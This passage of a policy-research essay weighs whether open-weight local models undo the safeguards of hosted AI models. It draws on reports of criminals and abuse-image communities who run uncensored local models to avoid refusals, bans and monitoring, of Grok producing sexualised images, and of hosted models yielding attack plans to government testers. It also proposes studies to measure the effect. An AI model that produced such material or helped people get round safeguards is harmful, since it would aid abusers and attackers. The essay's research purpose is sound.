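Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes forum discussions in which criminals of every skill level were trying models on their own machines to avoid refusals, bans and surveillance. They exchanged cost estimates of $5,000 to $50,000 and expected to spend 3 to 12 months on training. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a local model was "more of a burden than something productive". Check Point found that hosted models remained more productive even for people with openly malicious aims.

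Check Point Research reports a similar experience among security researchers who built a legitimate tool for finding and exploiting software flaws. In their tests, the leading commercial models consistently wrote attack code that would compile, at about three cents per flaw. They rated the local models' code as often broken.

Check Point sells security products, so it has an interest in making AI-assisted crime look serious. Its finding that local models disappointed criminals runs against that interest, which makes it easier to believe.

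The most advanced malware in the digest was written with a hosted tool. A single developer used the paid version of a coding tool from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to write VoidLink, a program for controlling computers after a break-in. The developer produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week, work that would normally have taken three teams about 30 weeks. Check Point Research first thought a group had written VoidLink, and discovered how one person had done it only because the developer accidentally exposed the planning documents.

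That developer already had deep knowledge of security and so is one of the experts the formula leaves out. The case also shows a limit of the forum evidence. Forum members mostly used chatbots like search engines, while the person who got the most out of AI worked from detailed plans and left few public traces. Capable criminals may be using local models just as quietly, although VoidLink's developer didn't need one.

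Both sets of evidence largely predate the strongest open-weight models. One model criminals were installing at the time of Check Point's research was a 2023 model with 33 billion weights. The Cambridge archive's data end on 10 July 2026, a few weeks after Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and 17 days before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. If criminals avoided local models because they performed poorly, that reason is now much weaker for anyone with access to a server.

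Offenders may still stay on hosted services because they are convenient. They can open an account and start at once, without buying or renting a server, and can switch providers after a ban. Some forum members already regarded DeepSeek's models as less restrictive than American ones. As open-weight models improve, offenders may therefore first move from strict providers to companies that host them with weaker safeguards.

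### Company and standing

Hughes and colleagues offer a social reason why uncensored models have attracted much interest but little use. New members of hacking forums want to belong to a community as much as they want to learn. They make friends, pick up the group's values and gain standing by showing skill. A chatbot can explain a technique, but it can't give them a reputation among other hackers. When forum owners tried to revive their sites with chatbots, some members objected that they had come to talk to people.

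Newcomers also do things mainly to feel like hackers, such as installing a specialist operating system or paying for trivial criminal services. Trying an uncensored chatbot and posting its answers seems to have served the same purpose. A download or a request for access may therefore show that someone is interested in hacking culture, but not that they intend to commit a crime or have become able to.

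If this argument is right, giving someone knowledge in private does less to create a cybercriminal than the overlap argument assumes. This argument applies best to people who join a group for companionship. A thief who only wants money has less need of admiration, and a loner planning an attack may never have wanted to join a group. Samuel Hunter worries that a model might encourage someone like this loner, who has no other social connections. For such a person, the model could take the place of a group.

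A community can also teach its members to use local models. Newcomers then get company, status and technical help from the same people, which raises *a*, the share who find and run a model. Hughes and colleagues saw little of this among hackers, but investigators have seen a great deal of it among people who make abuse images.

### Violent plots and the records they leave

Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the terrorism benchmark, also tracks violent incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. It links these incidents to more than 70 deaths, and they involved at least 11 AI tools.

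These totals don't separate hosted from local models. Even a list of the tools might not show which kind offenders used, because people can use a model such as DeepSeek through its developer's app or run it on their own computer. The number of deaths in attacks where someone used AI also doesn't measure what AI added, because some of the attackers might have killed as many people without it.

The best-documented cases, such as those in Florida, Brazil and Tumbler Ridge, involve hosted models, but hosted-model cases are also the easiest to document because the provider holds records. When someone uses a local model, police might find the conversations, but only if they already have a reason to seize the computer, they can unlock it and the owner hasn't deleted the conversations.

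Suppose that 60 people plan attacks with the help of AI, 40 using hosted models and 20 using local ones. If investigators discover the AI's role in 60 per cent of the hosted cases and 15 per cent of the local ones, they will know of 24 hosted cases and 3 local ones. Local models would account for a third of all cases but a ninth of the known ones. If only five of the plotters had used local models, there would be a 44 per cent chance that investigators knew of none of those five cases.

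The bias is probably strongest for plots that police stop early, because police sometimes first learn of a plot through a provider's monitoring. After a completed attack, police usually search the attacker's devices whatever the attacker used. An uncensored model with saved conversations would be striking evidence, and prosecutors would have good reason to mention it. Completed attacks should therefore give a less biased picture of which channel people choose, although there are fewer of them.

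Tech Against Terrorism points out that arrests and prosecutions cover only cases that reached a criminal charge, and reflect what people did months or years earlier. Many of the incidents in a tracker from mid-2026 would therefore date from a time when local models were considerably weaker.

A plot planned with a hosted model doesn't support the overlap argument, because the model's safeguards failed to stop it. A plot planned with a local model would support the argument only if the attacker needed the model's help and hosted models would have refused to give it. An attacker who chose a local model for privacy and asked it questions any chatbot would answer gained concealment but no new ability.

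Tech Against Terrorism is most concerned about individuals who radicalise themselves. It thinks encouragement and small corrections over a long exchange can affect such people more than any single dangerous answer. If the exchange is with a local model, no provider can notice it.

### The rise in abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, has legal permission to search for and assess child sexual abuse material. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-made abuse images and videos for 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts put 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

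The increase continued in 2026. IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first six months, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). This count covers still images only, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which also reports that more children had told a British service that someone had faked a sexual image of them.

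AI-related reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house, rose even faster. They went from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 1.5 million in 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026).

| Count | Earlier period | Later period | Rise in monthly rate | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
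| AI videos found by IWF | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 | 265-fold | Analysts searching in new places |
| AI still images found by IWF | 4,512 in 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | 2.8-fold | Analysts searching in new places |
| British children's reports of faked images | 397 in 2025 | 420 in the first half of 2026 | 2.1-fold | More children knowing about the service |
| AI-related reports to the American clearing house | 67,000 in 2024 | More than 1.5 million in 2025 | 22-fold | Companies checking more files |

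The American figure is the weakest evidence about local models. Companies send many of these reports, and no company monitors the use of a local model. Reports can also concern known images that someone uploaded, as most of Anthropic's did in early 2026. The children's reports are better evidence of the harm, because they come from victims and don't depend on where analysts search.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The totals could also be too low, because many fakes now look like ordinary photographs and analysts record an image as AI-made only when its source or metadata indicates it. Even so, search habits alone cannot explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443, particularly as the technology for making realistic videos was improving quickly over the same period.

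### Evidence that offenders chose open models

The supply of open video models expanded greatly in 2025, so the timing is consistent with open models having had an effect. Closed video models were also improving, so timing alone can't separate their effects. Offenders' own statements are better evidence. According to IWF, open models remain offenders' "tool of choice", and some dark-web forums ban people who try to make the images with hosted services. Members say they fear that a provider could keep their data and identify them.

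Europol (2026), the European Union's police agency, reached a similar conclusion in a report to member governments, attributing the fast development of this material primarily to better open models, along with the people who adapt them. Most of the security advice offenders exchange is to run models only on their own machines. One dark-web board devoted to AI-made material had more than 165,000 registered accounts in March 2026. Some people will have held several accounts, and others may only have looked at images, so the figure doesn't show how many people made them.

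Offenders accept worse tools in return for privacy. IWF notes that open models are several months behind the best hosted ones, but this lag seems to matter little for offenders' purposes. Europol found that one image model from 2022 remains popular because it suits beginners and weak computers. For this offence, *c* is therefore close to 1 and has been for years.

The community also keeps *a* high. Experienced members publish guides, answer beginners' questions and share small add-on files that adapt a general model to a particular subject. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 adapted models on one forum. One person who makes and shares them had received more than 3,000 thank-you messages on a single forum. According to Tangermann, Rebecca Portnoff, an expert on AI and child safety, told Bloomberg that offenders now use more than 500 open models, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier.

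It is less certain how many of these people are new to the offence. Europol quotes a forum user who wanted to try a tool after seeing what others had made, and says that guides and simple applications have brought in beginners. But many forum members were already offenders with large collections of abuse material, and the model let them make their own images, including images of children they know. Under the formula they count as newly capable of this act, though the total number of people who commit some offence against children may have risen less.

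IWF has seen no evidence that AI images work as a safer substitute for photographs of real abuse. Offenders often train models on photographs of real victims, so a child whose abuse ended years ago can appear in new images. Others use ordinary photographs of children who have never been abused.

### Hosted tools and a different group of offenders

Hosted services have also produced sexual images in very large numbers. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users create sexualised pictures of real people with very few restrictions. IWF cites an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. That estimate covers all the sexualised images Grok produced, including those of adults, so it isn't comparable with IWF's count of illegal images that its analysts found. It does show how many sexualised images one popular service can produce when its safeguards are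 weak. Tangermann reported in October 2026 that xAI's models were still producing child abuse images.

Members of dark-web forums mostly stayed away from Grok because they thought using it could get them arrested. In January 2026, one member shared 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok. Three were illegal under British law, all in the least severe category, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) could not confirm how the person had made them.

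Teenagers appear far more often in cases involving "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude and take no technical skill to use. In a British survey that the IWF cites, 12 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram groups circulated thousands of fake sexual images of people from more than 200 schools and universities and from the military. More than 80 per cent of the people police eventually arrested were teenagers.

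Such cases are probably the best evidence that AI has drawn new people into this kind of offence, and many of the offenders did not need to run a model themselves. However, an app's operator may be running an open-weight model on a server, in which case the published weights contributed to the harm even though the user never downloaded them. Hughes and colleagues found a seller on a criminal forum in 2023 who charged $1 for each fake nude. They infer from the existence of paid services that safeguards on mainstream tools were keeping some people out, and suggest that changes in the price could show how well the safeguards were working.

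Better safeguards on hosted tools would therefore do a lot to stop casual offenders but much less to stop the dark-web communities, whose members already avoid hosted tools and share what they need with each other. Local models seem to have changed what those members can do, and the offence would probably have grown more slowly without these models. But local models don't account for the whole rise in fake sexual images, because weakly protected hosted services have reached a different and perhaps larger group.

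The forum evidence is biased in the opposite direction from records of violent plots. Analysts see what people post in forums that attract those who most fear the police, and some of these forums forbid any use of hosted tools. Local models therefore look more dominant there than they are among everyone who makes such images. People who use a local model alone and share nothing appear in neither the forums nor the providers' records.

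### Why the pattern may not carry over to weapons

Of the three kinds of offence, abuse imagery fits the overlap argument best. Many people want the images, mainstream hosted models refuse to make them, local models are good enough, and a helpful community makes local models easy to run. If *c* and *a* were both 0.9, local models would undo 81 per cent of what hosted safeguards prevent. If *a* stayed at 0.9 but *c* were 0.1, meaning only one person in ten could succeed at the task with a local model, local models would undo 9 per cent.

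The second calculation probably fits weapons better, because a model can make an image itself but can only advise on building a weapon. Someone making an image can also see immediately whether it came out as intended.

The communities also differ. Tens of thousands of people can compare images and improve each other's models from home. Far fewer people want to build a biological weapon, and they would have to carry out dangerous experiments before they had any results to share. A forum for them would also be an obvious target for the police. Without such a community, each person would depend much more on the model, and a novice would need a better model than a laptop can run.

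Weapons-related misuse is harder to detect than abuse imagery, because a person planning an attack with a local model need not upload anything. Offenders who share an abuse image expose it to discovery, even if they made it on a private machine. In November 2026 OpenAI began offering vetted organisations a free tool that looks for abuse images, including AI-made ones. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at one company testing the tool confirmed 72 per cent of its high-confidence alerts as previously unknown abuse material.

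The preference for privacy could also carry over to weapons. Abuse-image offenders fear arrest enough to put up with slower, less capable software, and a careful terrorist might do the same. That would raise *a* for weapons without making the local model any better at helping to build them.

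## What evidence would settle the question

Settling the question requires knowing how much ungated access changes the amount of serious misuse. For each kind of harm, that means how many more offences people commit when they can run uncensored local models than they would if only providers with safeguards offered the same models. Researchers have to estimate this difference because nobody can observe what would have happened without the published weights. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was not yet good enough to do this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Later trials and forum studies have provided some of the data needed, but nobody has measured the whole effect.

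Local use is hard to measure because only the user sees it. The worst attacks are so rare that even a large change in their number could be due to chance. Hosted and open models also improve together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If offences rise by 5 per cent a month because hosted models keep improving, the six months after a developer publishes a model's weights will have 34 per cent more offences than the six months before, even if no offender downloads the weights.

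### How rarity limits measurement

Suppose people attempt some kind of attack twice a year on average, and ungated access raises that to four. Researchers count the attempts for *T* years before the change and *T* years after. They want no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting an increase when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling if it is real.

If attempts occur independently, the variance of each count equals its average. The researchers can then expect the later count to exceed the earlier one by 2*T*, with a standard deviation of √(2*T* + 4*T*). A one-sided 5 per cent test requires a difference of at least 1.645 standard deviations. To pass that bar 80 per cent of the time, the expected difference has to be another 0.842 standard deviations higher, or 2.487 in all:

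**2T = 2.487 × √(6T), so T = 2.487² × 6 ÷ 2² ≈ 9.3 years**

The researchers would therefore need about nine years of data before the change and nine after. A larger increase would take much less time to detect. If attempts rose from 200 to 400 a year, the same calculation gives 6.18 × 600 ÷ 200², or 0.093 years, so they would need about a month of data before the change and a month after.

| Increase in attempts | Data needed on each side, starting from 2 a year | Data needed on each side, starting from 200 a year |
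|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 9.3 years | 34 days |
| By half | 31 years | 16 weeks |
| By a quarter | 111 years | 13 months |
| By a tenth | 649 years | 6.5 years |

Researchers would need records from 2017 to 2035 to test the effect of Kimi K3's weights on the rarer attack. AI, policing and politics will have changed so much over that period that researchers could not attribute a doubling in attacks to one model.

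The number of real offences also varies more than this calculation assumes, because offenders copy one another and police run campaigns. If the variance is five times the average, every period in the table becomes five times as long, so about a month becomes nearly six months, which is still practical. If the effect isn't too small, researchers can measure it directly for common offences such as image abuse, fraud and routine hacking. For mass-casualty attacks they need indirect evidence, such as how often people succeed at separate steps of a similar task.

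### A trial with four groups

The completed uplift trials mostly compared people who had models with people who had only the internet. To isolate the effect of ungated access, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups and give them all the same task. The success rates below are invented.

| What the group can use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| Internet and a hosted model with safeguards | 14% |
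| Internet and the same hosted model without safeguards | 30% |
| Internet and a local uncensored model, plus the safeguarded hosted model | 18% |

People in the local group can also use the safeguarded hosted model, because a real misuser could use both. With these results, the unrestricted model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points over the internet alone, which corresponds to *U*. Safeguards remove 16 of those 20 points, so *g* is 0.8. The local model restores 4 of the 16, so *c* is 0.25. The trial would not measure *a* if the researchers handed over a ready-to-use local model. They could instead give people a laptop and a budget and let them find and install one, which would measure *c* and *a* together.

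If people with the unrestricted model did no better than people with only the internet, the sceptics who point to libraries would be right about that task. If the safeguarded model helped as much as the unrestricted one, the safeguards would have no effect, and local models would add little. The overlap argument would gain the most support if the local group nearly matched the unrestricted group and did far better than the group with only the safeguarded model.

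Such a trial would have to be large. Researchers need about 46 people in each group to distinguish 10 per cent from 30 per cent with the same error rates as before, and more than 1,000 in each to distinguish 14 per cent from 18 per cent. The eight-week laboratory trial had 153 people in total, so a trial of that size could show that an unrestricted model helps but would probably miss the contribution of local models. Computer tasks are cheaper to run with thousands of people, but the results may not apply to physical work.

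The harmless tasks that make a trial ethical could also spoil it, because they don't trigger safeguards. The two hosted groups would then get the same help, and *g* would look like zero. A provider could avoid this by choosing a harmless subject and setting its refusals, filters and bans to treat that subject as forbidden. Participants would then meet realistic obstacles without learning anything dangerous. They still wouldn't fear arrest, so the trial wouldn't measure how much records deter people from misuse.

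The choice of task also matters. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes a test by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. A trial of planning might therefore show little difference between a safeguarded model and an unrestricted one, while a trial of laboratory work on viruses might show a large difference.

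Zhang proposes that evaluators state which kind of attacker they have in mind before they start, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. In a four-group trial, evaluators would set the participants' skills, budget and time in advance. Otherwise a developer could decide after seeing the results that the people who benefited were not the attackers it was worried about.

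### Offence rates before and after a release

For common offences, researchers can compare the number committed before and after a developer publishes a major model's weights. This is harder when the hosted model comes out shortly before the weights. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. Even for an offence that happens 200 times a year, 11 days is too short to separate the effect of the hosted model from the effect of the weights.

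Researchers could estimate the effect of uncensored weights by comparing two similar offences. Mainstream hosted models would refuse to assist with one, such as making fake nudes of real people, but would assist with the other, such as making fake product photographs for online scams, because the requests look harmless. Better image models should increase both, but uncensored weights should mostly increase the nudes. Suppose that after uncensored weights are released, the nudes rise from 200 to 300 cases a month and the product photographs from 200 to 260. If the nudes had followed the same trend as the photographs, they would also have reached 260, so the weights may have added the other 40 cases, about 15 per cent more than expected.

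This estimate is wrong if something else affects only one of the two offences, such as a new law against fake nudes or a campaign that encourages victims to report them. For hacking, autumn 2026 would be a particularly bad time to run such a study. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws about three months after the release of Kimi K3's weights. Criminals could exploit those flaws with any model or none. The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of harm, because it rises when defenders search harder.

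A model's release date also doesn't mark exactly when misuse would start to rise, because people need time to remove the model's refusals, shrink it and learn to use it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes the expected effect of AI on terrorism as "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and a gradual effect would not show up as a jump after any one release.

Studying several releases would make the results more convincing. If the offences that hosted models refuse to assist rose faster than the comparison offences after each of five releases, chance would produce that pattern only about 3 times in 100. That would be strong evidence for the overlap argument for those offences. A precise estimate of the difference that was close to zero would favour the sceptics, but an imprecise one would support neither side.

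### Where banned users go

A provider usually doesn't know what users do after it bans them. Providers could check how many banned users open accounts with other providers by comparing scrambled versions of phone numbers and payment details, which would reveal matches without exposing their full customer lists.

Suppose AI providers followed 1,000 people banned for serious misuse and found that 300 had opened accounts with other mainstream providers, 100 had opened accounts with companies that host open-weight models, and 600 had disappeared. Those 600 may have given up, returned under another identity or begun using a local model, so the share who moved to local models could be anything from zero to 60 per cent. The providers would need another source, such as interviews, to narrow that range.

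If most banned users were found on other hosted services, the provider with the weakest safeguards would matter more than local models. If most disappeared and the related offences fell, the bans would seem to be working. If they disappeared but the offences continued at the same rate, local models would be a plausible explanation, but so would undetected accounts on hosted services.

Providers normally give the harshest penalties to the worst users, so a simple comparison could make bans look useless. For minor violations, a provider could choose at random between a warning and a short suspension, then compare how many people in each group tried again. It could not ethically do this with someone who seemed to be planning violence. Tracking bans would also miss people who avoid hosted models from the start.

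### How researchers have measured displacement elsewhere

Criminologists have long studied whether people switch to another method when one becomes unavailable. In a well-known example, British gas suppliers gradually removed poisonous carbon monoxide from household gas. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) compared suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and 1975. Suicides by gas fell from 2,368 to 23, and total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide was increasing in most of Europe.

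Suicides by other methods therefore rose by 324. If that whole rise came from people who would otherwise have used gas, displacement cancelled only about 14 per cent of the fall in gas suicides. Clarke and Mayhew could establish this because they had a count of all suicides, whatever the method. A study of hosted safeguards needs to count offences however people commit them, since a fall in misuse of hosted models might only mean that misusers have moved elsewhere.

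The finding gives some reason to doubt that everyone who is refused will install a local model. It applies best to impulsive acts, because a suicidal crisis often passes and gas had been available in most homes. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may likewise lose interest if the app refuses. Someone who has spent months planning an attack is much less likely to give up. A local model is also a closer substitute for a hosted model than other methods of suicide were for gas, so a larger share of people could well switch.

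Studies of attack-for-hire websites are closer to the present question. For a small fee, these sites flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it fails. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examines five years of attack records to see what happened after police intervened. Attacks fell only briefly when police closed individual sites, but they fell for 13 weeks when a large hacking forum shut its market for such services. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined closures with arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least 10 weeks.

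Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022. More than half the sites closed in its first wave came back, typically within a day, but the replacements had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. Worldwide attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent. A second wave of closures had little effect on the number of attacks, although some operators left the business.

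These results suggest that even a small inconvenience can put off many casual offenders, at least for a while. Police closing a hosted uncensored model would probably have a similar effect, because it also depends on customers finding a website. Removing models from download sites should mostly affect newcomers, because existing users keep their copies.

The researchers also had data from internet sensors, which recorded the attacks themselves, whichever website had sold them. Most AI misuse has no comparable source of data. With fraud or planning an attack, for example, victims or police have to report the offence, and they often can't tell whether anyone used a model.

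### Traces on seized devices

Police who seize a computer can often find out whether its owner ran a local model. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, installed three popular programs for running such models on clean Windows and Linux systems, then examined the disks and memory. The traces included users' questions in readable text, logs of which models they had run, and signatures that identify model files. One of the programs, llama.cpp, has no standard location for its files, so an investigator has to search more widely.

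If police forces looked for these traces in every case of a given type, or in a random sample, researchers could estimate what share of known offenders used local models. At present police may look only when they already suspect AI. The share of examined devices with traces would then overstate use among known offenders, while the share of all known offenders found with traces would understate it. If examiners checked 200 devices from randomly chosen cases and found no trace of a local model, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of such devices held detectable traces. If examiners can detect only half of all use, the limit for actual use would be about 3 per cent.

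Investigators would learn more from recovering the questions an offender asked a local model than from finding the model itself. They could put the same questions to the hosted models of the time. Seeing which questions those models refused would help show whether the local model gave the offender a new ability or only privacy. Providers would have to keep old models and their filters available for this test. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which has already made it harder for scientists to repeat earlier work.

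Murtuza assumes that the suspect has not encrypted the disk or used a tool that destroys deleted files, and the study does not cover models on rented servers. These gaps matter most for careful offenders. Seized devices also come from people the police have caught, so even a complete search would not cover people who got away or never attempted anything.

### Interviews with offenders

Interviews can reach people who gave up, or who switched models after a refusal, and left no useful record of either. In the summer of 2025 and early 2026, Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria, who said they had started using AI years earlier. The interviews show that researchers can get such accounts even from former members of very violent organisations, though members of an armed group may be quite different from lone attackers because they can share skills and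 equipment.

To help settle the dispute about ungated access, an interviewer would need to know which models a person tried, how they ran them, what a hosted model refused to do and what the person did next. If most people said they gave up or asked another person for help, *a* would be low. If many said they moved to a local model and completed something they could not do before, that would be evidence for the overlap argument. The answers would also help sort the banned users who disappear from providers' records into those who gave up and those who went elsewhere.

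Interviewees may exaggerate their skill or blame a model for their own decisions. Others will keep quiet about offences unknown to police. Many won't know whether an app they used was running an open-weight model. An interviewer could check some answers against seized devices or account records, and would learn more by talking to people soon after arrest, while they still remember the details. Former members of a group are also an unrepresentative sample, since they survived, left and agreed to talk.

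### Attacks too rare to count

For biological and chemical attacks, researchers could count earlier steps that are more common, such as attempts to buy restricted materials. If those attempts rose from 200 to 400 a year, researchers could detect the change within a few months, while detecting a similar rise in attacks might take decades. But this works only if the proportion of attempts that lead to an attack stays the same, and a model that helps people solve technical problems could raise that proportion without changing the number of attempts.

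The lack of past attacks is weak evidence too. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns of the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem. It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophe scenarios and combine them with numerical estimates. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

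Forecasts can also provide evidence. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public estimated the chance of AI-caused disasters and future losses from cybercrime. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to the dispute because it covers safeguards as well as biological risk.

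To isolate the effect of ungated access, forecasters or insurers would have to make each estimate twice, first assuming that developers keep publishing the weights of their best models and then assuming that they stop. The difference between the two would be an estimate of that effect. It would only be as good as the evidence behind it, and forecasters who had read the same few trials would tend to make the same mistakes. Cybercrime losses become known each year, so researchers could check which forecasters had predicted them correctly, though skill at predicting cybercrime may not extend to biology.

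### Nine predictions about a first major attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and colleagues published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and describes two hypothetical examples. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible.

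Interviewed in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defined a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. Casper expects the attacker to have used either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

Predictions about whether the attack will be cyber, biological or chemical have little bearing on the choice between hosted and open models. Casper's expectation about the kind of model is more relevant, but an attack using either a local uncensored model or a badly protected hosted one would fit it. Those two outcomes would have very different implications for the overlap argument. Only an attack using a well-protected hosted model would contradict the expectation. Forecasters would have to agree beforehand on what counts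 as poor safeguards, since after an attack people could describe any model that helped as poorly protected.

A sharper prediction would name one channel and give a probability. Suppose supporters of the overlap argument say there is an 80 per cent chance that the first major attacker will rely on a local uncensored model, and sceptics say 40 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two sides equally likely to be right should raise the supporters' chance of being right to about 67 per cent if the attacker uses a local uncensored model, and lower it to 25 per cent if the attacker uses a hosted one.

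The type of model an attacker used would be only part of the evidence, since the attacker might have chosen a local model only for privacy. A single attack also would not show how many other people had tried the same thing and failed.
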